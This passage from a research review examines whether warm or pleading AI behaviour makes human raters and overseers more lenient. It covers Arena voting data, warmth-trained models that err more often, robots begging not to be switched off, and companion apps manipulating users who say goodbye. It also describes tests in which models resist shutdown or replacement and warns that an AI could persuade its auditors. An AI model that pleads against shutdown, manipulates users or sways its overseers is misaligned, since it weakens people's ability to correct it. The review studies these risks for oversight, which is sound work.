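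The labels are uncertain, especially for politeness, so the results for friendliness deserve more trust. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their agreement on whether politeness was relevant to a pair was little better than chance. In a separate comparison of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more polite than GPT-4o according to labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash (a strength of 0.47), but less polite according to labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.22). The two sets of model labels gave closer results for friendliness (0.48 and 0.35).

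### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, Arena was testing a related but not identical version, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues later gave the public version the same prompts that the Arena version had answered and compared the responses. The Arena version was friendlier in at least 92% of comparisons, complimented the user more in at least 92%, and was more verbose in at least 97%.

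The episode shows that a model's manner on a leaderboard can be very different from its manner in public use. It doesn't show that friendliness won votes, because the Arena version also gave longer answers and used more formatting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. The site let some developers test many variants and publish only the best result, with no guarantee that the listed model matched the one available to the public.

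This kind of selection lets voters' tastes affect a model even if nobody trains on the votes. If a developer submits 27 variants that are equally accurate but differ in manner, the variant with the most popular manner is the likeliest to come first. Luck also inflates the winner's score. Among 27 variants of exactly equal appeal, the top one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. (Later in April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had become too flattering.)

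### Human-like tone

Some evidence seems to count against a bias from rapport and liking. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human-like chatbot answers sound and found that people mostly prefer the less human-like ones. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how likely each text is to follow "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said". A greeting such as "Hello!" scores high, and computer code scores low.

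Across five datasets, the answers people preferred were 1–4% less human-like than the ones they rejected. The gap was largest in PRISM. The only exception among the PRISM topics shown was greetings, where the preferred answers were 3% more human-like, though this could be due to chance. Age, gender, race and familiarity with chatbots did not explain the preferences.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human and had people compare it with the original on 500 prompts. The less human version won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who preferred the less human version often found it more concise, and some disliked a chatbot that claimed to be sorry. Those who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging, although others found it "too friendly".

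The correlation between human-like tone and warmth was 0.45, so differences in one account for only about a fifth of the differences in the other. Human-like tone correlated much more closely with social closeness (0.87), the language of friends and partners. The two studies partly conflict on whether people prefer warmer answers. Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers in PRISM were 1% less warm, using a measure based on whether a text sounds more like a friend or mentor than a stranger or dictator. Findeis and colleagues found that people favoured friendlier answers in the same dataset.

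The other PRISM results suggest an explanation. Voters rewarded polite language (0.15) and formal language (0.17) but penalised casual language (−0.05). They may like a chatbot to be courteous but dislike it when it talks like a friend. A study that groups all warm language together could find a preference for or against it, depending on whether its warm answers are mainly courteous or mainly casual. "Happy to help!" may also lose votes simply because it takes up space.

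### Confident answers and missed errors

None of these vote records shows whether manner affects a rater's ability to spot mistakes. An older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), tested whether a confident manner does. Crowdworkers marked errors in chatbot answers while a separate group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single quality score can hide them.

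The study also found something close to a reverse halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer isn't necessarily wrong and the instructions asked them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their judgment of each kind of error. A good first impression could likewise lead them to miss errors.

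In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either hesitantly or assertively. They checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates, and compared those with the crowdworkers' marks. In hesitant answers, crowdworkers reported false statements and misrepresentations of what the user had provided 5–8 percentage points less often than the researchers did. In assertive answers, the gap was 17–22 points.

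This is closer to leniency than anything in the Arena votes, because the study compared judgments with an independent count of errors. But the researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, and the instructions changed more than confidence. When told to be assertive, for example, Llama 2 introduced a recipe for sloe gin by calling it "classic, delicious, and versatile" and saying it would be "delighted" to help. Some of the effect may therefore come from warmth. The models are also several generations old, and their errors may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

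Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, which raised the possibility that training on such scores would make models more assertive. Llama 2 did sound more assertive than other models that people rated equally highly, but it differed from them in other ways too. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model more convincing and its answers harder to judge, but did not make it better at the tasks. Raters working to a time limit approved more wrong answers after the model was trained this way.

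Later work partly supports this account. Findeis and colleagues (2026) found that people still favored confident answers in all three datasets. People also favored correct answers, choosing the more accurate one 68–76% of the time when accuracy differed. This suggests that correctness has more influence than the 2024 study might suggest, although raters still chose the less accurate answer in roughly 24–32% of those pairs. We can't tell from these figures whether confidence was the reason.

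### How much warmth matters

People tend to vote for warmer answers, but how strongly varies a lot. Arena's 53% for friendlier answers is close to the 55% in the training example, while MultiPref's 71% is far above it. Neither result is a direct test of that assumption, because the friendlier answers may also have been better in other ways.

Length usually has more influence than friendliness. This is clear in Arena's regression, and it also holds across each of the three datasets as a whole, mainly because almost every pair of answers differs in length. When two answers differ noticeably in friendliness, though, the friendlier one can have about as much of an advantage as the longer one. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence. The preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones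 940, and the preferred answers were slightly more joyful and affectionate.

Together, these features leave most of the variation in people's judgments unexplained. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding a dozen features of the text raised this only to 25.6%. A small bias can still matter if a developer trains on the votes, but a rater's choice on any one pair is hard to predict from tone.

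A preference for warmth is leniency only if it makes people more accepting of faults. To test this with the refund question, a researcher could have one group choose between a curt, correct "61" and a friendly, wrong "60", and another between the same curt "61" and a plain "60". If people choose the wrong answer more often when it is friendly, warmth has made their choices less accurate.

The closest existing data concern agreement with the user, which is sycophancy rather than warmth. In about 5% of Arena pairs, one answer agreed with the user more, even where the user was wrong, and people chose that answer about 65% of the time. MultiPref's annotators chose such answers only 32% of the time. Arena users had written the questions themselves, so they may have been defending their own mistakes.

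Findeis and colleagues have published their labels, so researchers could run a rough test for warmth as well. They could take the pairs in which one answer is more accurate and check whether people choose it less often when the other answer is friendlier. The result would depend on how well Gemini judges accuracy, and the two researchers who labelled a sample by hand agreed with it on which answer was more accurate only 72–75% of the time.

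Arena's "both bad" votes might be even more useful, because they show when a voter thought neither answer was good enough. A vote for one answer doesn't show this, since the voter may still think both are poor. If people marked equally faulty pairs as "both bad" less often when the answers were warm, that would be evidence that they judge warm answers more leniently.

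## Experiments with warm and neutral chatbots

Unlike vote records, experiments can separate warmth from the other things that make an answer attractive. Researchers have compared the same answers written in different tones, and trained versions of a model that differ mainly in manner. Most participants were paid members of the public, and none took part as a trained overseer. They were usually taking a chatbot's advice, which is related to judging a chatbot but not the same task.

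### What warmth does to a model's accuracy

Most of these experiments give the warm and neutral chatbots the same number of mistakes, but in practice the warm one may make more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to sound warmer, from the small Llama-8b up to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies with more empathy, informality and validation, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies.

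The researchers tested the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9). The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

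The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. A red-teamer who asks a warm model only exam questions without such remarks will therefore probably underestimate how often it misleads people.

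Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so the training procedure probably doesn't explain why the warm models did worse. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

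The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. An auditor who looked only at these results would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

These models date from 2024 and were trained with a simpler method than large developers use. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. One explanation they offer is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns to write like a warm person may pick up the habit. If so, developers could perhaps avoid the problem by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

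If warm models do err more, leniency towards them costs more. Suppose that a model is wrong in 12% of its answers and its warm version in 19.4%. The neutral judge in the earlier signal-detection example missed 22.7% of faults and the lenient judge missed 32.6%. This is how many errors each would let through in 1,000 answers:

| | Original model | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 27 | 44 |
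| Lenient judge | 39 | 63 |

With the same leniency, judges miss 12 extra errors from the original model and 19 from the warm one. Their miss rates are invented, so only the pattern matters.

### The same answers in two tones

The closest thing to a direct test of whether warmth makes people accept errors is *The Decision to Verify*, in which Mert Yazan and two colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions that tend to trip chatbots up. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. (The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants is more famous.)

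A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random, all from either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's answers. It kept the facts the same but opened with "Amazing question!", added emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

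Participants could check information by questioning the chatbot, pressing a button that opened a Google search, or using any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The table gives the estimated effect, in log-odds, of the warm chatbot compared with the neutral one. An estimate of 0.72 means the odds of agreeing are about 2.1 times as high (e^0.72).

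| Outcome | Log-odds | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreed, all answers together | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Chose the correct option, all answers together | 0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.5 | .388 |
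| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 1.3 | .751 |
| Opened an ordinary website | −0.59 | 0.6 | .502 |

The doubled odds correspond to a smaller rise in probability. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that a typical participant agreed with a neutral wrong answer about a third of the time and a warm one about half the time. For right answers, agreement rose from about 75% to 85%.

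### A pull towards agreement

The researchers stress the result for wrong answers because it is the only one in the table that reaches the usual .05 level. They suggest that warmth nudges people to side with the chatbot when they are unsure and other sources contradict it. That may be right, but the effect seems to appear in other cases too, since the estimate for right answers is almost the same. The two estimates differ by 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.48 if we treat them as independent. One p-value is just below .05 and the other is just above it, which is no reason to think that the effects differ.

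Estimated agreement rose with warmth for both right and wrong answers, as it should if warmth makes people more inclined to agree in general. If warmth had instead made people worse at noticing errors, agreement should have risen only for wrong answers. In signal-detection terms, the pattern looks like a lower threshold for agreeing rather than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

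A general pull towards agreeing with the chatbot would also explain why accuracy hardly changed. Agreeing more makes people more accurate when the chatbot is right. The loss when it is wrong is smaller because each question had four options, so some people who switch to the chatbot's wrong answer would have chosen another wrong answer anyway.

Agreeing with a chatbot a little more often might be harmless for an ordinary user, since it will usually help if the chatbot is right 95% of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the other 5%, and a tendency to agree makes that harder even if it improves average accuracy.

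The evidence for all of this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on wrong answers runs from an odds ratio of about 1.1 to about 3.9, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The table contains eight tests of warmth. If warmth had no effect, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one test came out below .05, though this is only a rough guide because it treats the tests as independent, and they aren't. When right and wrong answers are combined, the effect on agreement is not significant, even though there is twice as much data. There were also only six questions.

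The analysis also controls for two ratings that participants gave after each question, which were how confident they were and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. But a warm manner could change these ratings by making a chatbot seem more capable, so controlling for them could hide part of warmth's effect or exaggerate it.

The finding that warmth didn't change checking is also uncertain. The data are compatible with warmth cutting the odds of opening an ordinary website to a tenth or tripling them. Participants' habits varied so much that an effect of tone would have been hard to detect. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to look elsewhere. For a developer choosing raters, their general trust in chatbots may matter more than the chatbot's tone.

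When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its manner, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. One complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers infer from the others' silence that warmth influences people without their noticing. It could equally mean that warmth had little influence on most of them.

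### Chatbots that people like but don't follow

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, then a psychology doctoral student there. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, an AI voice answered moral questions, such as what to do if a restaurant undercharges you. People liked the humanlike voice better but followed the robotic one more.

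The third experiment was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. People who played against a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played against a robotic one cooperated at a steady rate. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike partner that let them down. In the fourth experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, people didn't consistently obey either kind of agent.

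Scott-Sharoni attributes the results to automation bias, which would lead people to give a robotic-sounding AI more authority than one that sounds like a person. The trivia result is a correlation with people's own ratings, so it can't show that a humanlike manner made them resist. Georgia Tech's account also omits sample sizes and effect sizes. The direction of the results is interesting, but it's impossible to tell how strong the evidence is.

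*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the next experiment by the team that ran *The Decision to Verify*, also had a surprising result. In the experiment, 407 people in the UK were asked to decide on a budget for an invented city at risk of flooding. Participants first read an expert assessment, said whether they approved the budget the experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

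All four versions of the assistant had the same counterarguments for every participant. Each version was either neutral or warm (again meaning greetings, praise and emojis), and either explained its points in general terms or *contextualised* them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made it about 7 points less persuasive (p = .031), as did adding personal context alone (p = .033). With both added, it was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, that praise may have made people suspect it was trying to persuade them, and that a personal reference may have seemed out of place from an assistant with a neutral tone.

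Neither the assistant's tone nor its personal references had a detectable effect on what people decided. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, so its arguments clearly had a large effect. The 7-point result is shaky. The sample was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, and the separate effects of warmth and context were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the answers' length and readability.

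### A preferred but worse financial adviser

People may also prefer a chatbot that serves them worse. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people from a university, 31 of whom supplied usable data on the adviser's personality. Each participant played an invented investor, such as one who wanted steady dividends from established companies. They explained the investor's needs to an AI adviser, discussed four stocks with it, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each, then did the same with a second adviser. One adviser had an extroverted personality and the other a conscientious one.

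The researchers compared each participant's ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.12 after participants talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Participants were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale, p = .005) and rated the two about equally for knowledge of the stocks.

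The experiment can't show that charm hid bad advice. The instructions for the extroverted adviser made it agreeable and open, but also low in conscientiousness. If its advice was worse, low conscientiousness may be the reason. The gap in quality could also be due to chance. Rankings of only four stocks vary so much that, with about 30 people per adviser, a difference of 0.14 is roughly one standard error.

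The study does show fairly well that people judged the quality of advice poorly, whatever the adviser's personality. In a companion experiment with 29 people, one adviser knew the investor's preferences and the other didn't. Rankings were better with the informed adviser (0.31 against 0.11), and much better when it had understood the preferences correctly. Yet participants rated the two advisers significantly differently on only one of seven questions. Takayanagi and colleagues point out that people new to investing have little to judge an adviser by. Many raters are in the same position when they score answers on subjects they don't know, and manner may influence them more than it would an expert.

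### Why the results conflict

The two experiments that used trivia-style questions conflict most clearly. People agreed more with the warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify*, while Scott-Sharoni's participants deferred less to an AI they found humanlike. One possible reason is that Scott-Sharoni's participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, so following it meant giving up their own. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot's answer was on the screen from the start.

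The flood experiment fits this pattern, since people there also committed themselves before meeting the assistant. A larger study fits it too. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) recorded the opinions of 1,000 people in the UK on a topic such as space exploration, then had them discuss it for a few minutes with an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5. People rated the extroverted version warmer (3.42 against 3.03 out of 5), but the two versions shifted their opinions by the same amount.

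Perhaps a chatbot's warmth makes people more likely to accept its answer when they have none of their own, but does little to change an answer they already have. This is a guess based on very few experiments, none of which varied whether people formed an answer before or after seeing the chatbot's. It would be easy to test on raters, and useful if true. A rater who has already counted 61 days has less reason to be swayed by a friendly chatbot that says 60 than one who reads the chatbot's answer first.

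Warmth also took different forms across the studies, including emojis and praise, a humanlike voice, and an extroverted personality. These are not interchangeable. As the work on human-like tone in the previous section showed, a text can sound human without sounding especially warm. Participants also rated the neutral chatbots above the midpoint on seven-point scales of warmth, at 4.8 in *The Decision to Verify* and 4.5 in the flood experiment. These experiments mostly compare a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one, so they may understate the difference between a friendly model and a curt one.

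Stakes could also matter. The participants were answering questions for small payments, spending a fictional city's money or investing for a fictional person. A professional red-teamer has a reputation to protect and is paid to find fault, which might weaken any tendency to agree. A rater with ten minutes per task and a quota may be under more pressure to agree than any of these participants were.

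The choice of measure probably matters most for oversight. An overseer's job is closer to rating a chatbot than to following its advice. Scott-Sharoni's participants complied less with humanlike agents but rated them better. Compliance matters most to a company that wants drivers to obey a safety warning, but if a company trains on ratings, a higher score for the more likeable agent could be a problem even if nobody follows its advice.

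A likeable model could also get higher ratings because a halo effect makes it seem more competent. Eder and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find one. People rated the extroverted model warmer but not significantly more competent (3.90 against 3.82) or more trustworthy (3.42 against 3.37). They did give higher ratings for competence, trust and warmth to a model that shared their opinion. In that study, what the model said affected people's judgment of its ability more than how it said it, so a model's agreement with its raters may bias them more than its friendliness does.

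## Experiments on switching off or faulting a machine

Overseers sometimes have to stop a model or report that it has failed, which is less comfortable than passively accepting a wrong answer. Psychologists have put people in roughly similar positions with robots, and more recently with chatbots that make mistakes or plead with users not to leave. The participants were students and members of the public, and none was judging a model for a developer.

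### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The participants planned a week of activities with it and then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants the robot was sociable, making jokes and claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the rest it was functional, politely recording each answer and moving on. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked, and the robot either stayed silent or begged them not to, saying it was scared.

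Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Whether the robot had been sociable or functional made no significant difference. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. This looks like reluctance to hurt, one of the routes to leniency described earlier, but the robot's plea, rather than its earlier friendliness, seems to have triggered it.

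Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited before switching the robot off, excluding those who never did. They had expected people to wait longest when the robot chatted sociably and then objected.

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People waited longest before switching off a functional robot that objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst confused people because the robot had shown no emotion before, and that they needed time to make sense of it. Participants who were keen on technology waited longer in these cases, perhaps out of curiosity. A long pause may therefore reflect confusion or curiosity rather than sympathy.

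The result for the functional robot is less certain than the published p-value of .004 suggests. The averages imply that the 14.4-second figure comes from only 14 people, whose times varied so much that a few very slow people could have produced that average. If we allow for this uneven spread, the gap between 14.4 and 6.2 seconds is a little under two standard errors. It is therefore safer to conclude that friendliness did not make people hesitate more, rather than that it made them hesitate less.

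People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards, which was one of the predicted effects of liking. An overseer who is fond of a model might likewise find it unpleasant to report a fault but report it anyway. In that case, asking overseers how they feel about a model would overstate the bias in their decisions.

### Agreeable robots and explicit instructions

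An older experiment seems to show that an agreeable manner makes people hesitate to switch a machine off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a code-breaking game with a cat-like robot for eight minutes. The robot gave either good or poor advice, and it either asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on in every condition.

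In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, all 38 people in the analysis switched off the robot. Agreeableness raised the average time they took from 15.3 to 34.5 seconds for the intelligent robot, and from 11.8 to 17.7 seconds for the unintelligent one. The groups had only 8 to 11 people each, and the researchers urge great care in interpreting the results.

The choice of baseline may explain why the two experiments disagree. Bartneck's disagreeable robot was pushy, so people may have been quick to switch it off because they disliked it. Horstmann's functional robot was distant but polite, which makes it a better stand-in for a neutral model. The friendly robots also differed, since Horstmann's told jokes and stories while Bartneck's asked permission. As the rater votes suggested, people may respond differently to courtesy and chattiness.

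The voice in Horstmann's experiment only gave people the option of switching the robot off, so they could leave it on without neglecting a duty, whereas overseers usually have instructions. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in advance to switch off a Nao robot at the end of a task. As they were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five of them (33%) left it on, close to the 30% in Horstmann's experiment. An explicit instruction doesn't seem to have made people much more likely to switch the robot off, though the two experiments differed in other ways. The 35 may also include people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do.

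Some of the students had supervised the robot, some had worked with it as an equal, and others had only talked to it. Their role had no detectable effect on whether they left it on. Supervisors were faster to refuse the robot's request but slower to grant it. Students with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to leave it on, and so were those who reported more tension about the request. Őrsi and colleagues measured attitudes beforehand but tension afterwards, so the decision may have caused some of the tension. All the students heard the request, so this experiment can't show how many would have left a silent robot on.

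The result on attitudes suggests that a person's general feelings about machines could matter when a company chooses overseers, since people who enjoy working with AI may be more likely to apply. But none of these experiments tested such people. Also, a small robot that says it is afraid of the dark may arouse more pity than a model running on a server.

### How people interpret a shutdown

The way a machine stops can also affect how people feel about stopping it. In Oberlender and Erel (2025), *It was Tragic*, 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them. The researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the arm's motors cut out at once and it collapsed, while for the others it folded slowly inward before shutting off.

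Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described this in negative terms such as "dying" or "dead", compared with three of the 20 who saw it fold up. Many of those who saw it fold up said it was going to sleep. The students also rated the folding arm as slightly more likeable (3.8 against 3.5 out of 5). The experiment suggests that people can see a shutdown as a death even if the machine has no face and hasn't spoken. If an overseer has to stop models regularly, a developer could avoid interfaces that make stopping one look like harming it. However, Oberlender and Erel measured what people thought after pressing the button, and did not test whether a gentler shutdown makes people more willing to press it.

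### A chatbot that makes mistakes and apologises

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, studied what happens after a chatbot fails. In their experiment, 244 people labelled 20 pictures with help from a chatbot, which labelled the first 12 correctly and the last eight wrongly. It then apologised, blamed dust, poor cooling and long hours, and promised to do better.

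The researchers varied three human-like cues independently. The chatbot was called either "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", with a matching picture. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or stated the facts flatly, and it either used emojis or didn't. Two raters scored how much emotional support participants gave in their replies. Participants later rated how willing they were to help the chatbot, for example by correcting a wrong label.

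| Cue | Emotional support in replies | Stated willingness to help |
|---|---|---|
| Human name and picture | Higher | No significant direct effect |
| Emotional language | Higher | Higher (4.11 against 3.76 out of 5) |
| Emojis | Higher | No significant effect |

Most people still gave little support. The published averages are on a logarithmic scale, and converting them back gives typical scores of about 1.7 out of 9 with none of the cues and 4.4 with all three. Scores up to 3 meant no emotional support, and 4 to 6 meant a limited amount, such as telling the chatbot not to worry.

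Empathy seemed to account for much of the effect. Emotional language was linked to more support and more willingness to help through both *cognitive empathy* (imagining the chatbot's situation) and *affective empathy* (feeling sympathy for it). The human name was linked to willingness to help only through affective empathy. Emojis raised emotional support without a detectable change in either kind of empathy. One participant who saw only the emojis wrote that "it seems cruel not to comfort it". But people rated their empathy after the conversation, so comforting the chatbot could have increased their empathy, rather than the reverse.

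People can help a chatbot without excusing its mistakes. A rater who corrects a wrong label is doing their job, so more willingness to help could improve oversight. Li and colleagues didn't ask how serious the mistakes were, whether the chatbot was to blame, or whether anyone should report it. One participant described being annoyed at whoever had failed to clean the chatbot's workspace. This hints that a sympathetic excuse can shift blame to someone else, though it is only one comment.

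An apology might also directly lead people to judge a machine less harshly. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave career advice based on gender stereotypes, cited an article that didn't exist, or got the time of a booking wrong. Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies for the same mistake, drawn from three kinds: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the cause, and one that acknowledged the effect on the user. Every apology came with the same correction.

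People preferred explanations overall, especially for the wrong booking time. When the mistake was stereotyped advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and some felt that blaming the training data was an excuse. They had no clear preference when the mistake was an invented article. If raters made the same choices, a reward model could learn to score mistakes higher when they come with an explanation, whether or not the explanation is true.

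The experiment doesn't show that apologies make people lenient. Participants rated how angry each kind of mistake would make them and whether they would stop using the chatbot, but Ashktorab and colleagues did not compare these ratings between apologies. A direct test could use the refund question. All participants would see a chatbot answer "60" and then correct itself to "61", but only some would see an apology. They would then rate how serious the original mistake was. Since everyone would see the same mistake, milder ratings from those who saw the apology would show that it made them more lenient.

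### Pleas when a user says goodbye

Companion chatbots are a closer parallel to an objecting robot, because they sometimes resist when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested 200 goodbyes on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. Five apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of goodbyes on average, and the sixth, a wellness app, gave none.

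In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Some got a friendly farewell. Others got a needy plea ("I exist solely for you, remember?") or a hook that appealed to their curiosity by saying there was one more thing to tell them. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated the company behind the app on 100-point scales. These are the results for three of the six replies in each experiment:

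| Reply to goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time in chat | Company is liable | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 58 | 46 |
| Needy plea | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 76 | 70 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 64 | 43 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing to the chatbot, but guilt and enjoyment did not. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 43% contained a courteous or softened response. One person reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." In 75% of the conversations, the person repeated that they were leaving.

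Staying longer in a conversation isn't leniency, and it could give a red-teamer more evidence. The ratings of the company are closer to an overseer's verdict, and they suggest that an obvious plea can make people harsher. The curiosity hook kept people talking the longest without significantly raising either rating. The hook is therefore a bigger concern than the plea, since people may not hold a subtle influence against the model or its maker.

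De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether a longer conversation made the curiosity hook more effective. Among 1,160 people, the hook worked about equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. As in Horstmann's experiment, the message at the moment of leaving had a clear effect, while the earlier conversation added little. Neither experiment is much evidence about red-teamers, who might build rapport over weeks.

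### Decisions about language models

Experiments in which people decide whether to shut down, retrain or report a language model are hard to find, and may not exist. Outside experiments, users have objected when companies retired models they liked. Researchers have started to study how models respond to such decisions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test in which a user is considering shutting down or replacing an AI system, sometimes the model itself. The model passes if it assesses the decision on its merits and offers to help with the change, and fails if it resists with practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of switching or the money already spent.

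These objections would be harder for an overseer to dismiss than a robot's fear of the dark, because some of them may be true. Replacing a model can disrupt people's work, so an overseer who changes their mind after hearing this isn't necessarily being lenient. An experiment would need to separate the merit of the argument from the influence of the model making it. Researchers could give participants a model's test record and a written argument against retraining it, telling some that the model wrote the argument and others that a human engineer did. They could also have participants first spend an hour with either a warm or a neutral version of the model.

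The test records should include some that justify retraining and some that don't, so that the results could show whether warmth had raised people's threshold for acting or made them worse at telling the two kinds apart. Recruiting working red-teamers and auditors would make the results far more relevant but would probably mean a small sample.

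## Persuasion and repeated contact

When a model argues against its own retraining, the overseer has to judge the argument as well as the model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI system with the wrong goals could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it. The danger would be greater if liking a model made its arguments more convincing, or if its influence grew over the weeks a red-teamer or auditor spends with it. Researchers have studied both possibilities, but with students and members of the public, who mostly discussed politics, trivia or their own relationships.

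### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

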